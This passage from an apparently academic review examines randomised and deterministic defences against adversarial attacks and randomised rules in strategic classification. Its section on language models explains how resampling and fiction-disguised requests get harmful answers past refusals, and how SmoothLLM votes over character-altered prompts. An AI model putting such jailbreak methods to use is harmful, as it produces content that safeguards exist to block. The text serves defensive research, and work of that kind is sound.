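Lucas and colleagues then tested whether fixing the noise makes a defence weaker against a white-box attacker. They used projected gradient descent to attack the original and deterministic versions of three defences on CIFAR-10, and concluded that determinism did not reduce robustness. Two of the three results support this. The two versions of randomised smoothing were equally robust once they used about five noisy copies. The second defence adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a model of ordinary images, and its two versions were almost equally robust.

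The third defence was DiffPure, the diffusion-based purifier described earlier. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and three patterns matched the accuracy with fresh noise. So most of the robustness came from the purification. The 21-point drop with one fixed pattern may mean that unpredictable noise protects DiffPure, or only that the attack worked poorly against changing noise, as attacks on many earlier defences did.

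Three alternating patterns are a reasonable compromise in this case. An attacker who resubmits an image gets at most three different draws, so the chance of success stops rising after the third try.

With fixed noise, the sampled vote no longer supports a certificate, because an attacker who knows the noise patterns can tailor an image to them. In the experiments, however, knowing the patterns made little difference to attacks on the smoothed classifier.

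Deterministic defences are also easier to check. Lucas and colleagues propose taking a slice of one to six dimensions through the space around an image, testing a grid of points on it, and comparing the errors with those that a gradient attack finds in the same slice. They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that other researchers had already broken. The grid found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while one run of the gradient attack found 63%. On an undefended network the figures were 98% and 92%. The larger gap on the defended network shows that the defence made errors harder for the gradient attack to find without removing them. With a randomised classifier, the evaluator would have to test every point on the grid many times.

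Their advice to avoid randomness applies to white-box attackers, and they accept that randomness can help against query attacks. The two findings are compatible because noise can slow an attacker's search but still let through someone who keeps resubmitting the same image.

### Can a secret key stop the retries?

A secret key can determine the noise or the choice of classifier for each input, as in the keyed filter described earlier, so resubmitting an input never gives a new draw. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed an early classifier of this type, which transforms each input with a secret key before classifying it. The attacker may know everything about the system except the key.

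Repeated queries are a good reason to prefer a deterministic defence. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) analyses a randomised defence that returns one of two outputs, but recommends a deterministic version because an attacker could repeat a query until both outputs appear. If both outputs are equally likely, this takes three queries on average, although the paper gives five. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against copying a model, likewise fixes its changes for each input, so an attacker cannot remove them by averaging repeated answers. However, the errors these changes cause are also permanent.

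Repetition can also show an attacker where the members of a randomised ensemble disagree. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* that such ensembles leak too much information to an attacker who probes them. Suppose an attacker sends each probe five times and trusts only consistent answers. Where two equally likely members disagree, all five answers match only one time in 16. The attacker discards most of the disputed inputs and keeps those that fool both members. With a keyed choice of member, all five answers would always match, so the test would reveal nothing.

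However, the key protects only against exact repetition. A good pseudorandom function gives an unrelated output if even one bit of its input changes, as *OnePath* (2024) explains. The attacker can therefore get a new draw by changing one value of an image by one brightness level, which nobody would notice. An image has thousands of values, so the attacker can make many near-duplicates. If each has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 of them again give the attacker a 90% chance. The attacker can also average out the noise again, because near-duplicates have almost equal true scores and independent noise.

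The defender could round the image before applying the key. If each value is rounded to a multiple of 16, a one-level change affects the result for only about one value in 16. An attacker who doesn't know where the rounding steps lie then needs about 16 tries for each new draw, while an attacker who does know needs only one. Coarser rounding makes new draws harder to get but cannot prevent them entirely. A chain of tiny changes connects any two images, so a rule that gave every pair of neighbouring images the same draw would give all images the same draw.

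Some services therefore compare new queries with earlier ones and block suspicious series. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread the queries over a long time, which forces the defender to store and search a long history. Limiting the number of tries helps against near-duplicate and identical queries, if the attacker cannot easily open new accounts.

The key must also stay secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) accepts a secret in a defence only if the defender can easily replace it and queries do not reveal it. Fresh random draws meet both conditions. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) addresses the second condition with a vote among many secretly generated random classifiers. The answer to a given query is very unlikely to depend on any one classifier, so it usually reveals nothing about that classifier.

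### What does a defender gain by hiding its choice?

Some attackers send no queries before the final attempt. They craft a perturbation on their own network and hope that it transfers to the target. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied whether a defender should tell such attackers that its model has a defence. They ran nine attacks using 181 defended and undefended networks, including the attackers' own. On average, attacks worked better when the attacker's network and the target were both defended or both undefended.

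The following table gives the target's error rate on ImageNet under one of the attacks:

| Attacker's network | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender openly uses a defended model, the attacker will choose a defended network too, and the error rate is 36.41%. Secretly using an undefended model 21.5% of the time makes the attacker's two options equally good and lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, to 36.07%. Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points.

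Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, but their comparison supports a narrower claim, because the open defender in their model has to commit to one type of network instead of mixing types. A defender could publish the 21.5% figure and lose nothing, since neither choice would give the attacker more than 36.07%. Only the result of the draw has to stay secret, though this protects the defender only if the attacker cannot test the target first.

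The attacker's choice of network mattered much more. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from a defended network raised the error rate of defended targets by 17.2 points, compared with 4.6 points for the best attack from an undefended network. Evaluations that used only undefended networks therefore made these targets look safer than they were.

### Voting over altered prompts

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Repeated sampling raises the chance of at least one harmful answer.

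SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the idea of randomised smoothing to prompts. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then checks which answers comply with a harmful request and returns one that agrees with the majority. Robey and colleagues designed it for attacks that append an optimised string of seemingly meaningless characters. Changing a few characters often stops such a string from working.

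The vote helps only if the attack fails on most of the altered copies. If each copy has a 30% chance of getting a harmful answer, a majority of 11 copies will get one about 8% of the time. If the chance per copy is 70%, the chance of a harmful majority rises to about 92%. A harmful request in ordinary sentences, perhaps disguised as fiction, can still be readable with a few wrong characters, so SmoothLLM offers much less protection against it. Each additional copy takes another run of the model, and changing more characters makes answers to harmless prompts worse.

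Voting over altered prompts therefore works best against one fragile kind of attack and is not a general safeguard. Developers also use defences that do not depend on random alterations. For example, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 screen prompts and answers with separately trained models.

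## Does a random rule deter people who adapt to it?

Loan applicants may open or close a credit card to pass a scoring rule, and students may retake an admissions test. Moritz Hardt and colleagues named such cases *strategic classification* in 2016. An institution publishes a rule, people change their features if passing is worth the money or effort, and the institution then classifies them by the changed features. The standard model assumes that these changes don't affect whether someone is really qualified, for example whether they would repay the loan.

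Unlike an attacker, people who adapt to a rule partly share the institution's goal, because they all want to pass and the institution wants the qualified ones to pass. A change leads to an error only if an unqualified person makes it.

### A pass mark or a slope

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants have scores from 1 to 100, and those with 50 or more are qualified. Passing is worth 1 and each extra point costs ⅓, so nobody will raise their score by three points or more. Suppose there is one applicant at each score.

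With a pass mark of 50, the unqualified applicants at 48 and 49 raise their scores and pass. A pass mark of 52 stops them, because even the applicant at 49 would need three more points. Every decision is now correct, but the qualified applicants at 50 and 51 have to spend ⅔ and ⅓ in effort to pass. Braverman and Garg call this wasted effort the cost of strategy, and define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus this cost.

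The institution could instead raise the chance of passing gradually, from 0 at a score of 48 to ⅓ at 49, ⅔ at 50 and 1 at 51. Each extra point then raises the chance by at most ⅓, which equals the cost of gaining that point, so nobody raises their score.

| Rule | Who moves | Expected wrong decisions | Effort by qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 50 | 48 and 49 | 2 | 0 |
| Pass mark of 52 | 50 and 51 | 0 | 1 |
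| Gradual rise from 48 to 51 | nobody | ⅔ | 0 |

The gradual rule is the most efficient of the three, but the pass mark of 52 is the most accurate. Randomness is better here only if the comparison includes the applicants' effort.

Braverman and Garg prove that some rule of the gradual kind always has the highest possible efficiency. Their proof takes any rule f and builds a new one,

g(x) = the largest value of f(y) − cost(x, y) over all scores y.

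The new rule gives people at x, without moving, the chance of passing they could have had by moving, minus the effort the move would have taken, so nobody gains by moving. An unqualified person's chance of passing never rises, which can only help accuracy. A qualified person's chance falls by no more than the effort saved. The theorem requires a single feature. Moving to a less qualified value must take no effort, and moving in several steps must never take less effort than moving directly. Effort must also count at least as much as accuracy.

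If only accuracy matters, a random rule helps when the institution can't raise the pass mark far enough. Suppose only the applicants at 99 and 100 are qualified. Even with a pass mark of 100, the applicant at 98 moves up and passes, which is one error. Accepting applicants with probability ⅓ at 98, ⅔ at 99 and 1 at 100 reduces the expected number of errors to ⅔. In Braverman and Garg's smallest example, half of the applicants have each of two scores, and moving up costs ½. Every deterministic rule is right 50% of the time, while a rule that always accepts the higher score and accepts the lower one half the time is right 75% of the time.

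Randomness can also separate people who can imitate each other at no cost. Suppose applicants are split equally among the values 1, 2 and 3, and only those at 1 are unqualified. Moving from 1 to 2 costs nothing, and moving from either to 3 costs 0.9. No deterministic rule can separate the people at 1 from those at 2, so it is right at most two thirds of the time. Suppose instead that the institution always accepts 3, never accepts 2 and accepts 1 with a probability of 0.1. The people at 2 move to 3 because they gain 1, which is more than the move costs. Those at 1 would gain only 0.9, which is what the move costs, so they stay. The rule is right about 97% of the time because the qualified people at 2 move to where they will be accepted, while the unqualified people stay where they are usually rejected.

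### Will the institution keep its promise?

If nobody moves under the gradual rule, the institution knows that all the scores are genuine. It would then make fewer errors by ignoring the published chances and accepting everyone with 50 or more. Applicants who expect this will start moving again. Braverman and Garg prove that, under their assumptions, whenever a random rule is more accurate than every deterministic one, the institution can do better still by breaking its promise once people have responded. Random rules therefore need a credible commitment, which is harder to secure when many colleges or lenders each make their own decisions.

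Braverman and Garg suggest making the features noisy instead. In the example with two scores, suppose a test always gives qualified people a 2 and gives unqualified people a 1 or a 2 with equal probability. The institution can accept everyone with a 2. Cramming would raise an unqualified person's chance of acceptance from ½ to 1, but it takes effort equal to that gain, so it isn't worthwhile. The rule is right 75% of the time without the institution tossing a coin.

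Noise can also help when changing a score is harder for some groups than for others. In one of the paper's models, two groups are equally qualified, but one finds it somewhat harder to change its scores. The most accurate single pass mark suits the larger group, so it is less accurate for the smaller one, whether the smaller group finds change harder or easier. With enough noise, nobody in either group changes their score, and the rule is equally accurate for both. In some cases overall accuracy also rises.

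### Drawing one of two rules

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the question to any number of features and any class of classifiers. The institution publishes a probability distribution over classifiers and draws one for each person after that person has changed their features. As with the mixtures discussed earlier, the best distribution can't do worse than the best single classifier.

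Their Theorem 1 gives two conditions under which a random rule does strictly better than the best single classifier. The best single classifier must make some errors, and two classifiers must tie for best, with no pattern of behaviour that is a best response to both. They prove this by mixing the two evenly. They argue that because people can't respond in the best way to both classifiers at once, at least one of the two makes fewer errors than it would alone.

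This last step wrongly assumes that the best response for the applicants is the worst one for the institution. Suppose a lender has two rules, each of which accepts holders of a different certificate, and each certificate costs three quarters of what a loan is worth. No applicant has either certificate yet, and 90% of applicants would repay. Under either rule alone, everyone buys the right certificate and passes, so the lender is wrong about the 10% who would not repay. Under an even mixture, a certificate gives only a 50% chance of a loan, so nobody buys one, and the lender rejects everyone and is wrong about 90% of them. No uneven mixture has an error rate below 10% either, although both of the theorem's conditions hold.

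If only 10% of applicants would repay, mixing instead reduces the error from 90% to 10%, though rejecting everyone would do just as well. Geary and Gouk later replaced the theorem with an exact formula that accounts for whether the people affected are qualified. Wherever an even mixture changes the outcome, it removes errors about unqualified people and adds errors about qualified ones at the same rate. It therefore has a lower error than the average of its two classifiers only if most of the people affected are unqualified, counting twice anyone who would game whichever classifier was used alone but is deterred by the mixture.

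Another of their theorems bounds how far a randomised classifier fitted to n examples falls short of the best one. The bound depends only on the complexity of the underlying deterministic classifiers, which would mean that learning a distribution over classifiers takes about as much data as learning a single one. However, the proof assumes that the same pattern of responses gives the largest gap between training error and true error for every possible sample, and the definition of a best response doesn't guarantee this.

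### Learning a rule while people adapt

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, study a learner that publishes a new rule for each applicant. An opponent chooses who applies next. Applicants make one of a limited number of possible changes if they need it to pass. The learner then sees the application, including any change, and finds out whether the applicant was qualified. Let Δ be the largest number of changes open to any applicant.

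Suppose a plain application can have any one of ten documents added to it, and an applicant who has a document can leave it out. There are ten candidate rules, each of which accepts only applications with one particular document. Whatever rule a deterministic learner publishes, the opponent can make it err:

- If the rule accepts plain applications, the opponent sends an unqualified applicant with a document, who leaves it out and passes.
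- If the rule accepts nothing, the opponent sends a qualified applicant with a plain application. All ten candidate rules would have let this person add the right document and pass.
- If the rule accepts some document but not plain applications, the opponent sends an unqualified applicant who already has that document.

In each case, at most one of the ten candidate rules is wrong. After 1,000 applicants, the learner has made 1,000 errors and the best rule has made at most 100. In general, the opponent can force any deterministic learner to make at least Δ times as many errors as the best rule. An opponent can also force errors in online prediction, but here the ratio grows with the number of possible changes.

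Even when one candidate rule is perfect, the opponent can force Δ − 1 errors. With 1,000 documents and 1,000 candidates, that means 999 errors, whereas a majority vote would make at most nine if nobody could adapt. The majority vote fails when people adapt. No document is accepted by most of the candidates, so the vote rejects everyone, including an endless series of qualified applicants with plain applications. Ahmadi and colleagues fix this by accepting any application that at least a share 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining candidates would accept. This limits the errors to at most (Δ + 2) times the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, or 165 for ten possible changes and a million candidates.

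### Should applicants see the draw?

A learner can randomise by publishing only the probabilities and drawing the rule after the applicant has moved. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this hardly helps, because the opponent can still force an expected error of at least ½ on every applicant if changes are free. In the example with ten documents, the learner makes at least 500 errors in 1,000 rounds and the best candidate rule makes at most 100, so the regret is at least 400 and grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

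If each change costs slightly more than half of what passing is worth, the opponent can still force an error rate of about ¼, even against gradual rules under which nobody makes a change. This does not contradict Braverman and Garg, because their applicants come from a fixed population, whereas the opponent here picks the worst person for each rule.

The learner can instead draw the rule first and show it to the applicant. The opponent, who chooses the applicant, still knows only the probabilities. Regret can then grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

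Showing applicants the draw helps the learner here, even though showing it to the attacker made randomness worthless in every earlier setting. In the ten-document example, suppose the learner draws one of the ten candidate rules with equal probability. A qualified applicant with a plain application always passes if they see the draw, because they can add the right document, but fails 90% of the time if they have to guess. An unqualified applicant who holds one of the documents passes 10% of the time in either case. Secrecy therefore hurts only the qualified applicant, whom the learner wants to accept. The learner still has to hide the draw from the opponent who selects the applicants.

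To learn which candidate rule is best, the learner occasionally accepts everyone. Nobody then has a reason to change their application, so the learner sees a genuine one and can work out how every candidate rule would have handled it. The method in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) also learns from rejections, since a person who fails has not changed anything. Its regret is of the order of √(T ln N) for T rounds and N candidate rules, as in ordinary online learning. For a million rounds and 1,000 candidate rules, ignoring constant factors, this is about 2,600, compared with about 67,000 for the earlier method against an opponent who reacts. The learner accepts everyone in about 2,600 of the million rounds, which a lender might find expensive.

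Randomising helps less when one candidate is perfect. Hutton and colleagues construct cases in which every learner, randomised or not, makes at least on the order of √T or N errors, whichever is smaller. A deterministic learner that tries the N candidates one by one makes fewer than N errors, so in these cases randomising reduces the number of errors by at most a constant factor once T exceeds N².

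### Identical applicants, different outcomes

Under the gradual rule, one applicant with a score of 50 may pass while another with the same score fails. Braverman and Garg note that the law may forbid this, and Geary and Gouk expect existing regulations to limit the use of random rules. The objection is particularly strong here because nobody moves, so the institution knows that an applicant at 50 is qualified. It turns down one in three such applicants only to discourage others from gaming the rule.

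But the pass mark of 52 also burdens these applicants. A person at 50 has to spend ⅔ to gain 1, a net benefit of ⅓, while the gradual rule gives them a ⅔ chance of passing even if they spend nothing. In this example, applicants at 49, 50 and 51 are better off on average under the gradual rule than under the pass mark of 52, and no applicant is worse off.

Deterministic rules can also treat equally deserving people unequally. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) argues that any deterministic procedure that makes mistakes divides equally deserving people by whether they have the deciding feature. If a court's procedure convicts some innocent defendants because of a certain fact, innocent people to whom that fact applies have no chance of acquittal. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove that when people adapt, deterministic thresholds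 violate individual fairness, roughly the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. They also give conditions under which a random rule satisfies it.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, go further and argue that fairness often requires random allocation. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that some people can have stronger claims than others to a good such as a kidney or a job. If two people have equal claims to one kidney, they should have equal chances of getting it. It would then be odd to give no chance to someone whose claim is only slightly weaker, so Broome proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims. Jain and colleagues add that predictions of merit are uncertain, and that a fixed rule repeats its mistakes on the same people. They report that over 60% of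 Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring tools, so one error can shut a person out of many jobs.

This is a good argument for lotteries among people with real claims to something scarce, but it is weaker for a lender that could serve every creditworthy applicant. Independent draws at many institutions also undermine deterrence. If ten lenders apply the gradual rule independently to the same score, an applicant who needs only one loan can raise the chance of getting it from 0 to 98% by moving from 48 to 49, still at a cost of ⅓.

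*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) also reports the objection that simple randomisation burdens whoever is unlucky rather than the people whose cases are most uncertain. A lottery weighted by uncertain claims can avoid this, but a rule designed for deterrence may not, because its probabilities depend on how hard it is for people to change their features.

People's reaction to a random decision also depends on which step is random. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) discusses an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which a judge must sentence ten convicted people but has only five prison beds. Choosing five at random for prison seems unacceptable. Yet people tolerate hearing the cases in random order and releasing the last five because the prison is full, although each person's chance of prison is the same either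 way. Applicants may accept luck in a noisy exam more readily than a coin toss after it, which is another reason to consider Braverman and Garg's noisy features.
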